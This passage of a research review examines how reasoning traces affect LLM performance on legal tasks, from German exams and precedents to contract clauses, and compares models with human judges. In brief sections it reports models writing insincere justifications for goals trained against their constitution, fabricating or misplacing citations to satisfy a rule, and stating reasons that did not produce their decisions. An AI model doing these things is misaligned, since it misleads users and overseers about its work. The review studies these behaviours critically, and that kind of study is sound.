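The last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that reasoning closed:

share closed = (score on − score off) / (100 − score off)

For GPT-5.6 Sol's citations, that is 5.3 / 57.8, or about 9%.

| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German case solutions | Qwen3-235B | 37.8 | 41.3 | 6% |
| German doctrinal questions | Qwen3-235B | 63.3 | 67.3 | 11% |
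| *Bluebook* citations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.2 | 47.5 | 9% |
| Precedents: assess one difference | Qwen3-235B | 30.0 | 78.7 | 69% |
| Precedents: find all significant differences | Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34% |
| Right version of a statute | GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 22% |
| Right version of a statute | Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 2.0 | Worse |
| Contract clauses | Qwen3 4B | 41.1 | 7.5 | Worse |
| Contract clauses | Qwen3 8B | 53.0 | 54.0 | 2% |
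| Contract clauses | Qwen3 14B | 47.3 | 38.7 | Worse |
| Blockchain constitution: ordinary proposals | Qwen-3.5-9B | 100.0 | 75.5 | Worse |
| Blockchain constitution: altered proposals | Qwen-3.5-9B | 100.0 | 68.5 | Worse |

The German scores are grades for answer quality, the contract scores are F1 multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers, so the shares are only roughly comparable between tasks.

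### Small gains on German cases and citations

Nagl and colleagues compared two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, only one of which writes out its reasoning before answering. They used the same prompts, settings and AI grader for both. On 531 short questions about legal doctrine, the reasoning version scored four points higher and cost about 43 times as much per answer.

The gain on full case solutions is less certain. The comparison covers only 30 solutions without a reasoning trace and 28 with one, and scores vary so much from case to case that the 3.5-point difference could easily be chance. Three of the 30 solutions without a trace passed, as did five of the 28 with one. The best commercial models scored about 28 points higher than Qwen3-235B on these cases, so reasoning closed little of that gap.

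The version without a reasoning trace also probably did not answer in haste. Its solutions averaged 1,356 words, twice the length of the reasoning version's. The prompt required the conclusion to come last, as in German student answers, so the model had to write out an analysis first. Switching off the trace therefore mostly moved the reasoning into the answer. The doctrinal questions are a better test of the trace's effect because both versions answered them in fewer than 80 words.

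When Dahl and Martínez set GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to medium effort in the *Bluebook* test, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 69.7% on citations for court documents and from 18.1% to 25.3% on citations for law reviews. They attribute most of the gain to better typography, such as italics and small capitals.

Putting the relevant pages of the manual in the prompt, with reasoning off, closed 36% of the gap, four times as much as reasoning did. Not having the rules was evidently a bigger problem for this model than answering without reasoning.

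### A large gain on precedents

A lawyer who wants to avoid an unfavourable precedent looks for a difference between it and the current case that would justify a different result. In an example from *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, a company lost a trade secret case against a former employee because it had taken no security measures. In a new case, another company has also taken none, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. This difference is significant if it supports the new company on an issue where the losing company had no supporting facts. Here, that issue is whether the employee had notice of confidentiality.

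The test turns this kind of argument into exact rules. Each case is a list of four facts, and a diagram links the facts to legal concerns by strong or weak connections. A weak connection is ignored if a fact favouring the other side has a strong connection to the same concern. A difference between two cases is significant if the other case lacks support on at least one concern the difference affects and has no alternative support on any of those concerns. A program works out the correct answers.

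Five reasoning models answered 253 questions on each of three tasks. All five scored 100% on Task 1, which asks for a list of the differences. On Task 2, which asks about the role of a single difference, scores ranged from 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5). On Task 3, which asks for every significant difference, they ranged from 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34% (Qwen3-235B). The version of Qwen3-235B without a reasoning trace also scored 100% on Task 1, but only 30% on Task 2 and 0% on Task 3.

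These results are the best evidence that answering with too little reasoning can cause failures. The prompt contains the rules, so the model has little to recall, and the answer depends on following several connections in sequence. The prompt also asks for a short, structured answer, so the version without a reasoning trace may have written little before giving its answer, unlike the same model on the German cases.

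The low scores on Task 3 partly reflect strict marking, since one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong. If a case has four differences and a model assesses each correctly 79% of the time, as Qwen3-235B did on Task 2, it will get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual Task 3 score of 34%. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 72% for GPT-5, or 52% with eight differences, the most these cases allow, but its actual score was 23%.

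GPT-5's errors must therefore have another source too. The Task 3 questions may be harder, because the researchers generated cases to suit each task. They also describe one rule in two ways. In the prompt, they tell the model to look for alternative support in "the other case", but in their worked example they look for it in the new case, even when the difference comes from the new case. If this ambiguity caused errors, they would lower the score most on the task where every item has to be right.

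### Did the wrong answers take longer?

The paper's title refers to the extra tokens that models spent on wrong answers. On Task 2, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for correct ones. Wrong answers were longer in eight of the ten comparisons (five models on two tasks), though one of those differences was only 27 tokens in about 15,000. The two exceptions were both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used fewer tokens on its wrong answers in each task. The pattern is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

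Differences in question difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, but uses 6,000 on each hard question and gets half right. With equal numbers of both, its correct answers will average about 3,400 tokens and its wrong ones about 5,600. Cutting the traces short would not help this model and might make it worse. GPT-5 did use more tokens on harder tasks, averaging 487 on Task 1 and 7,025 on Task 3.

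A better test would run the same question many times and compare the long attempts with the short ones. The researchers did examine the traces of two models on one Task 3 question. Qwen3-235B wrote the longer trace, repeating definitions and restating its goal, but applied the rules more accurately. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote a shorter trace, overlooked one connection in the diagram and wrongly called a difference significant. This is only one question, so it proves little about whether longer reasoning helps.

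### When more effort lowers the score

Wardas (2026) found the opposite in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, which tested how well models judge whether clauses from German employment contracts are lawful. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, came first with a macro-F1 of 0.60, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance also fell as reasoning effort rose, which is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the ranking, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in other ways too.

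Wardas blames an over-critical reading of ambiguous terms and rules out poor instruction-following or legal understanding. German courts can strike down a standard term because it is unclear or unfairly one-sided, so a lawyer reviewing one has to look for ambiguity. But a model that keeps looking will find a troubling interpretation of almost any clause, such as one requiring an employee to take on "other reasonable duties". The lawyer also has to judge which doubts are serious enough to matter, and a longer reasoning trace gives the model more doubts to judge.

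Even GPT-4.1's score was modest, so answering without a reasoning trace did not solve the problem. But answering too quickly can't explain a score that falls as reasoning effort increases.

Liu and colleagues' contract results look similar at first. They asked models 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts, such as whether a contract limits one party's liability, and the models had to quote the relevant text or reply that there was none. They tested five versions of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, F1 fell in four of them and rose slightly in the 8B model, although the paper's discussion lists that model among those that got worse.

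With reasoning on, all five versions were less likely to reply that a clause was absent when it was present. For the 14B model, the rate of such misses fell from 17% to 12%. Its F1 score fell anyway because an answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole passage that the experts had marked. The published F1 and F2 scores (F2 gives more weight to missed clauses) imply that the model fully covered 39% of the marked passages with reasoning off and 31% with it on. It quoted something but not the whole passage in 44% of cases with reasoning off and 57% with it on.

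Reasoning thus made the 14B model answer more often but quote in full less often. That might suit a lawyer who only needs to find the right page, but it would not suit one who copies the quotation into a report. The task involves finding text more than applying a rule to facts, so it is only indirect evidence about rule application.

Choosing the right version of a statute is closer to rule application, and the effect of reasoning on this task depended on the prompt. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* reports that more reasoning effort rarely helped. From low to maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1.4% and 2.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 13.1% and 14.6%. GPT-5.4 improved, but only to 23.7%. Qwen3-80B scored 8.0% without a reasoning trace and 2.8% with one.

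A strong hint in the prompt reversed that last result, with Qwen3-80B scoring 51.2% with a reasoning trace and 6.6% without one. The paper suggests that models have a default way of using the facts and legal rules to choose a version, which can hide their ability to reason. If so, the first problem was a bad approach, and the extra reasoning helped only after the prompt had corrected it.

Other legal tests also give mixed results. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which has models judge the quality of legal answers, finds that reasoning usually improves their accuracy. *HireWatch* (2026) tests compliance with US employment law when the prompt adds pressure, for example in a memo, and finds no consistent effect of reasoning effort. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on the main measure fell from 51% to 36% with low reasoning effort, but the median change between paired trials was zero, so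 a minority of trials moved the average.

### A constitution on the blockchain

Rizvi reports the largest harm from reasoning, in a small independent preprint. The study concerns Optimism, a blockchain network that has a written constitution and lets its members vote on proposals. Rizvi tested whether Qwen-3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on members' own computers, could block unconstitutional proposals. The model's weights were the same with reasoning on and off.

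The model judged ten proposals that the community had passed, and should have upheld them all. It also judged altered copies of the same ten, each with an added clause that let the Optimism Foundation take back tokens from people who had not voted for six months. Rizvi treats this as a violation of property rights presented as a sustainability measure, so the model should have struck down all ten. It judged each proposal 20 times in each mode. With reasoning off, it was right every time. With reasoning on, the results were:

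| Outcome | Ordinary proposals | Altered proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 151 | 137 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 3 |
| No valid verdict | 49 | 60 |

Of the 112 failures, 109 were runs that produced no valid verdict. The model was right in 288 (99%) of the 291 runs that did produce one. Reasoning therefore rarely led it to the wrong verdict, but often stopped it from giving one. The other 109 runs might have included more mistakes if they had finished, so 99% is probably a little high.

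Rizvi describes the missing verdicts as a cognitive collapse. The category covers runs that hit the 8,000-token limit, refusals, and output that had broken down, but Rizvi does not report how many there were of each. The limit probably doesn't explain most of them, because failed runs averaged about 18,800 characters of reasoning, or roughly 4,700 tokens by Rizvi's conversion of about four characters per token. That is slightly less reasoning than in the runs that correctly struck down an altered proposal. Many of the failed runs may have finished reasoning but not put the verdict in the required format.

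A missing verdict is still a fault in a system that has to vote before a deadline, and reasoning also raised the average time per verdict from 13 seconds to 226. But missing verdicts need a different remedy from wrong ones. If failures were independent, rerunning the model once whenever it gave no verdict would reduce the share of missing verdicts from 27% to about 7%.

Rizvi also argues that the extra reasoning sometimes led the model to accept the forbidden clause. Rizvi's evidence is that the model's traces were unusually long in those runs, but there were only three such runs, too few to support a general claim.

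The perfect score with reasoning off is less impressive than it looks, because all ten altered proposals contained the same added clause. Rizvi is right that guessing could not have produced this result, but a model that learned nothing about the constitution would have scored 100% by objecting to that clause.

### When false alarms must be rare

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar problem in models that flag unsafe text or answers that their sources don't support. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, by as much as 11 percentage points in models with extra training for the task. But when the researchers allowed very few false alarms, reasoning usually made the models worse at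 flagging these problems.

The researchers scored each text by the probability that a model gave to the label "unsafe", then set the threshold so that the model flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. Under this limit, one model with extra training caught 40.0% of unsafe texts with reasoning off and 13.8% with it on.

This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards zero or one, even when the model is wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during its reasoning. Raising the threshold can't remove many of these mistakes without also removing many correct warnings. When the model didn't reason first, more of its mistakes had scores near the middle, so a higher threshold could filter them out.

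The effect has exceptions. On a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off, because it already raised few false alarms on those questions. Averaging the scores from the two modes increased the figure to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues used models that are now old, but the question of which mistakes a longer trace removes also applies to newer models.

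### Following the rule by changing the facts

Reasoning can also make a model follow an instruction more closely but describe the world less accurately. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous articles from peer-reviewed journals on 25 topics in computer science. Many of the best-known papers in the field appeared at conferences, so the models had to exclude the most obvious answers. They could not search for sources or reply that they didn't know. Each model produced 250 references with little or no reasoning and 250 with more.

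| Type of reference | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely placed in a journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models broke the journals-only rule much less often, but they falsified or invented more references. In one case, a model assigned a well-known NeurIPS conference paper to an engineering journal and made up a volume and page numbers. Such a reference is hard to catch because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper. Niimi notes that a model could similarly present a lower court's ruling as a Supreme Court decision to meet a lawyer's request for binding precedent.

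Niimi calls this a trade-off between compliance and truthfulness, but it is an uneven one. With reasoning, the share of references free of these three kinds of error rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from about 21% to 49% for Gemini 3 Flash. These references are real journal articles, though some have mistakes in the details. Reasoning thus removed roughly 60% of GPT-5.2's failures and 36% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but it made some of the remaining failures more dangerous. Letting the models admit that they had no suitable article might have prevented part of the harm, but Niimi did not test that.

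### How much of the problem is haste?

The effect of more reasoning depends heavily on the task. It removed about a tenth of the failures on the doctrinal questions and the citations, and between a third and two thirds on the precedents. The precedent test supplied the rules, and its answers followed from them in several steps, so writing out the steps could greatly help a model that otherwise skipped some. On the employment clauses, and for some models choosing between versions of a statute, more reasoning added new failures and did not reduce the total.

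Even these shares may overstate the role of haste. The two versions of Qwen3-235B were trained differently, so part of the gain on precedents may come from the training rather than the reasoning trace. The reasoning version also got 21% of the questions wrong despite using an average of about 9,600 tokens to assess a single difference between two cases, so those mistakes are hard to attribute to haste.

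This range is too wide to predict much about constitutional arguments. A model with 70% accuracy would rise to 73% if reasoning removed a tenth of its failures, and to about 91% if it removed 69% of them. As in the precedent test, the prompt states the premises of these arguments, so the model doesn't have to remember them. But the arguments depend on words like "equal", and the results on employment contracts suggest that a model can think about such words for too long.

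## Why can long reasoning still be shallow?

A model can write a long legal analysis that covers every step of a test but barely connects the rule to the facts at each one. An accuracy score doesn't measure this, so someone has to read the analysis and judge how well each step makes that connection.

### Complete in form, thin in substance

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on recent European Court of Human Rights cases about Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. The Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. For each case, the model received the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average, and wrote an assessment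 and a verdict.

The researchers collected 30 cases and compared three prompts. The first left the method to the model. The second set out the four steps in detail, as a legal expert described them. The third had the model read the Court's guide to Article 10 and work out a method before turning to the case. Three senior law students then compared the model's answers on 22 of the cases with the Court's reasoning.

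| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 77% of these cases. The analyses scored about the same for comprehensiveness whether the verdict was right (4.27 on average) or wrong (4.20).

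Raina and colleagues call the analyses structurally complete but substantively shallow. Their close reading of individual answers supports this better than the average score, which was about four out of five. In one case, a Turkish prison had refused to hand over printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. With the expert's prompt, the model examined the legal basis at length but concluded only that its findings "strongly" supported calling the interference unlawful. An unlawful interference violates Article 10 whatever its purpose, so the model should have either found a violation at that point or concluded that the interference was lawful. Instead, it moved on to the next step without doing either.

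On necessity, the Court accepted that loose copies can hide messages and that prison staff cannot reasonably check large numbers of them. Published books do not carry the same risk. Both answers the students compared had the right heading for this step but missed this point, which mattered most, and each scored 2 out of 5 on the step.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model on lawfulness, which the Court treated as settled because the parties did not dispute it. The model did not have that information. It used about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, but OpenAI does not release that reasoning, so the students could judge only the finished assessment.

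### Two thousand words for half marks

The German test set from Nagl and colleagues allows a similar check on a much larger scale. It contains 581 exam cases from a journal for law students, 15 new exam cases, and the 531 short doctrinal questions on which a reasoning trace helped only slightly. For each exam case, a model writes a full solution. GPT-5.4-mini then compares it with an expert's solution and awards up to 100 points, including 20 for the result, 15 for subsumption and 10 for depth on the hardest problems. A solution needs 50 points to pass.

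Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 12 models on the published exams, averaging 62 points and passing 83% of the time. The two weakest models averaged 36 points and passed about 5% of the time. On the 15 new cases, the three strongest models averaged between 67 and 69 points. People working without AI, mostly law students with a two-hour limit, averaged 50.

Nagl and colleagues also looked for recurring faults in 6,959 model solutions to the published exams:

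| Fault | Leading commercial models | Smaller commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 words, but at most half marks on subsumption and depth | 20.2% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Well organised, but argued from the wrong legal rules | 3.3% | 7.1% | 11.0% |

The top row shows that length is a poor sign of depth, since one in five solutions by the leading models was long but still weak at matching facts to rules. Those models were not necessarily the shallowest, because they had the highest scores overall and a solution of 1,500 words could not fall into this category however shallow it was.

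Arguing from the wrong rules is a different problem from shallow reasoning, because a model that picks the wrong statute may still define its terms and match the facts to it carefully.

Verdicts that contradicted the reasoning were rare. In the exam solutions, 16 had a wrong result despite sound subsumption, and 18 had a right result despite weak subsumption. On the short yes-or-no questions, such mismatches made up about 6% of the answers. The true numbers may be higher, because the AI grader saw the verdict and the reasoning together and could have given the reasoning a lower mark when the verdict was wrong.

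### Which case did the Court overrule?

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) compared questions that require reading a judgment with one that a model can answer from the dates alone. The study used 236 US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled at least one earlier case. Five models from 2025 received the full text of the overruling decision, typically about 17,600 words, and answered three kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

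| Model | Which case did this decision overrule? | Did the later case overrule the earlier one? (Yes) | Did the earlier case overrule the later one? (No) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models answered the last question with the shortcut that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one. The shortcut is sound, and a lawyer would use it too. But it requires only the two dates, which the prompt supplied, so a score of 100% is no evidence that a model understood the judgment.

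Models made several kinds of mistake on the open question in the first column. When a decision overruled two cases, they often named only one. They also named cases that the judgment mentioned but did not overrule, or cases that it did not mention at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case, although it usually rejected that kind of impossibility when asked about it directly.

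Even the correct answers may overstate how well the models read. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases in 82% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to older legal language. Another possibility is that GPT-5 had learned in training which precedents the modern Court had overruled. The evidence for the date shortcut is also indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of scores and did not test whether removing or altering the dates changed the answers.

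### When a cue outweighs a condition

Reading a model's answers can show that its reasoning is shallow, but not why. To test a suspected cause, researchers have to change it and see how that affects the answers.

One suspected cause is that a prominent detail influences a model's answer more than a relevant condition does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Model Says Walk*, using a question that spread online in February 2026. The question asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking.

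The researchers' Heuristic Override Benchmark has 500 prompts in which a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated condition. In 19 scenarios, they varied only how tempting the cue was, for example by putting the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strongest cue, 76% with the middle one and 84% with the weakest.

For seven open models, they also measured the preference for walking at distances *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

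s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. As a comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the scores for the two destinations fell in much the same way as distance grew, with the car wash lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

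s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) − δ

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 in favour of walking to the coffee shop and 4.9 in favour of walking to the car wash, where the odds were still about 130 to 1 for walking. It began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car shifted its answer towards driving, but only as one factor weighed against distance. GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving to the car wash, mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

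This is good evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed the cue itself. It applies less directly to law, because a legal rule is usually in the prompt, whereas these conditions were unstated. When Li and colleagues stated the condition in a separate set of questions, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points in the three models that had missed it most often and by at most 7 in the others. They also measured the smooth curves without letting the models write any reasoning, so the curves describe immediate answers.

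That separate set consists of 100 pairs of questions that differ in one fact, and it also reveals the opposite mistake, which is applying a condition that no longer holds. For example, someone who wants their car washed should drive to the car wash, but someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted as if the condition still held in 18% of its answers to the versions where it didn't. GPT-5.4 did so in 31% and human raters in 10%. Telling four models to think step by step changed their ability to tell the versions apart by about one point at most.

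The over-critical reading that Wardas blamed for mistakes about employment contracts may be the legal counterpart: caution that does not depend on the clause.

### The verdict before the reasons

A model may also settle on a verdict and then write reasons to support it. Howe and Carroll (2025) produced this behaviour deliberately in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, towards particular goals, such as always preferring the safe option, and then gave it a constitution in the prompt that required the opposite.

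In one scenario, a visitor to a retreat can choose a garden with a good chance of hidden treasure or a grove with a few certain finds. Two models discussed the principles in their constitutions but still broke them. A model trained for safety, given a constitution that required it to seek the highest payoff and accept risk, chose the grove and argued that the certain finds were the highest payoff. A model trained to take risks, given a constitution that favoured safety, chose the garden because the treasure was "worth the risk".

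As training went on, the models followed their constitutions less, and an AI grader rated more of their reasoning as insincere. The researchers had changed the models' goals, so the experiment identifies a cause. In most settings, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. The effect was weaker without that request but did not disappear. The experiment shows that a model can write a principled analysis to support a preference it already has, but not how often models without such training do this with legal questions.

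Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it reached a decision before writing out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used this activity to predict whether a model would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to questions. Some of the altered models stated largely correct premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

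Other experiments found that some decisions form later in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two large models settled early on answers to easy recall questions but kept writing, while their reasoning on hard multi-step questions looked genuine. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, internal activity three quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision little better than the input text did, but by the end it predicted the decision almost perfectly. A new case with several disputed conditions is probably more like the hard questions, though a famous case might prompt simple recall.

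*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts fixed and changed the legal authority the model had to apply. One version might ask whether a state violated the right to private life, and the other whether the same facts amounted to inhuman treatment. The seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, their verdicts changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time.

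The same facts can violate both rights or neither, so an unchanged verdict is not always a mistake. The fairest comparison therefore uses pairs whose correct answers differ. Across 12 such pairs about confidentiality agreements, six models changed their verdicts between 50% and 67% of the time. Random guessing would change the verdict in 50% of pairs. A model that tried to apply each obligation and succeeded 70% of the time, with independent errors, would change its verdict in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. The models may therefore be ignoring the authority they name, or trying to apply it and often failing.

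Sadhu and colleagues found no sign that a verdict had formed before the model named the authority, but their method could hardly have detected one. They checked the internal signal only at the end of each sentence, and the models usually named the authority in the first sentence. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether verdicts depend on the authority than of whether they form before the model names it.

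### What do AI graders reward?

Graders could contribute to shallow reasoning by rewarding how careful an answer looks. If headings, citations and confident transitions earn high marks, a model trained on those marks will learn to produce them. This is plausible, but the studies of legal graders examine how well the marks match human judgement, not how training on them affects a model.

The clearest sign of such a preference comes from GPT-4o, an older grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), it marked other models' written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and gave them higher scores than the official examiners did. It particularly praised the answers' use of legal provisions and flow of argument, but largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had found.

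Not all newer graders make this mistake. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score the human rights analyses, and on average the models gave slightly lower scores for comprehensiveness than the law students did. But the models' scores agreed only weakly with the students' about which analyses were better, with correlations to the students' average score of 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

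Part of the reason is that the students hardly agreed among themselves on the exact score. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.09, since nearly all their marks were fours and fives. If *r* = 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's marks, the average of three has a reliability of

3r / (1 + 2r) = 0.27 / 1.18 ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect grader would then reach a correlation of only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks less poor. The same noise could make a link between good analyses and correct verdicts hard to detect.

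The German cases offer a better check on GPT-5.4-mini as a grader because human reviewers used more of the scale. Its marks correlated with theirs at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.64 on solutions written by models. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether it could replace each of five reviewers, meaning that it agreed with the others nearly as well as that reviewer did. It passed for three reviewers on human solutions and for none on model solutions. The 15 model solutions are too few to settle the matter, but the counts of shallow answers and wrong rules also come from this grader's marks, so they are rough.

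Some graders were also much more generous to model solutions than to human ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human solutions 7 points higher than the reviewers did, and model solutions 18 points higher. Fluent writing might explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this by varying the style of the solutions.

A detailed marking scheme can help. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) broke each case into legal issues and asked graders whether an answer covered each issue and decided it correctly. Strong AI graders agreed well with licensed Korean lawyers on 44 problems, but weaker open models did not.

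Including the wrong information in a marking scheme can make a grader less accurate, however. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to both versions of their paired questions, with a note on the condition being tested. In the versions where the condition did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the note, it agreed with the answer key on all 480 responses. In a small number of cases, the grader in Howe and Carroll's experiment accepted an answer that broke the constitution after reading the model's reasons, but rejected the same answer when it saw no reasons.

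Both experiments changed what the grader saw, so they identify causes of bad marks, but neither isolates a preference for legal form. To test for that preference, a researcher could take a sound case solution, remove the subsumption (the application of the rules to the facts), keep the headings and citations, and measure how far the mark falls.

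## Why do some experiments find that models follow the law better than judges?

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with an answer key or an expert's solution. When researchers compare models with judges and law professors, the models often do better than the people. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

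### Which state's law?

The case comes from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in a second state, and one sues the other in a third. The court has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim, which can determine whether a cap on damages applies.

Wyoming courts follow a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts instead follow a standard. They apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here points to the state where both parties live.

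| Court sits in | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. Klerman and Spamann gave each judge one version, with realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide.

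Posner and Saran, like the original study, count any departure from the correct choice as an error. They add that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The Wyoming cases therefore allow a fairer comparison, and in those cases the judges followed the law about 77% of the time.

The judges' errors followed a pattern, even though their overall score of 52% was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two states. According to Klerman and Spamann, judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule anyway. A judge who always applied the older rule would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong, scoring 50%. If half the judges worked under each test, scores of 77% in Wyoming and 52% overall imply about 27% in South Dakota. On that estimate,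 77% of the judges chose the law of the accident state when it was correct, and 73% chose it when it wasn't.

GPT-5 changed its answer when the governing law changed, but the judges mostly did not. Sympathy does not explain the gap, because Klerman and Spamann found no sign that it affected the judges either, though the judges did show some general bias towards plaintiffs.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but Posner and Saran mention in their conclusion that some other models strayed from the law as the judges did. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the models as completely consistent and the judges as occasionally wrong about the facts or the law.

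The experiment is narrow, though. Its eight versions contain only four legal problems, and the answer to each depends on three facts. Running them many times shows that a model is consistent, but doesn't test it on other legal problems. Klerman and Spamann's study came out in 2022, so the case may have been in GPT-5's training data. The judges faced no appeal or public scrutiny, and might have taken more care over a real case.

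### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment behaved the same way, whereas 31 federal judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent.

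The data on judges come from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. With only about 15 judges per defendant, the 45-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the later study with 61 judges found no effect of sympathy.

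Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak. A judge may lawfully give a weak precedent little weight, so its strong effect on GPT-4o does not clearly show that the model applied the law better than judges. The model may have given serious weight to this particular precedent, or it may treat any precedent as binding. An experiment that varied the precedent's strength could distinguish between these explanations.

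The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, so a losing party could not have known from them that sympathy played a part. In his lecture, Posner listed a similar problem as an obstacle to AI judges: a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

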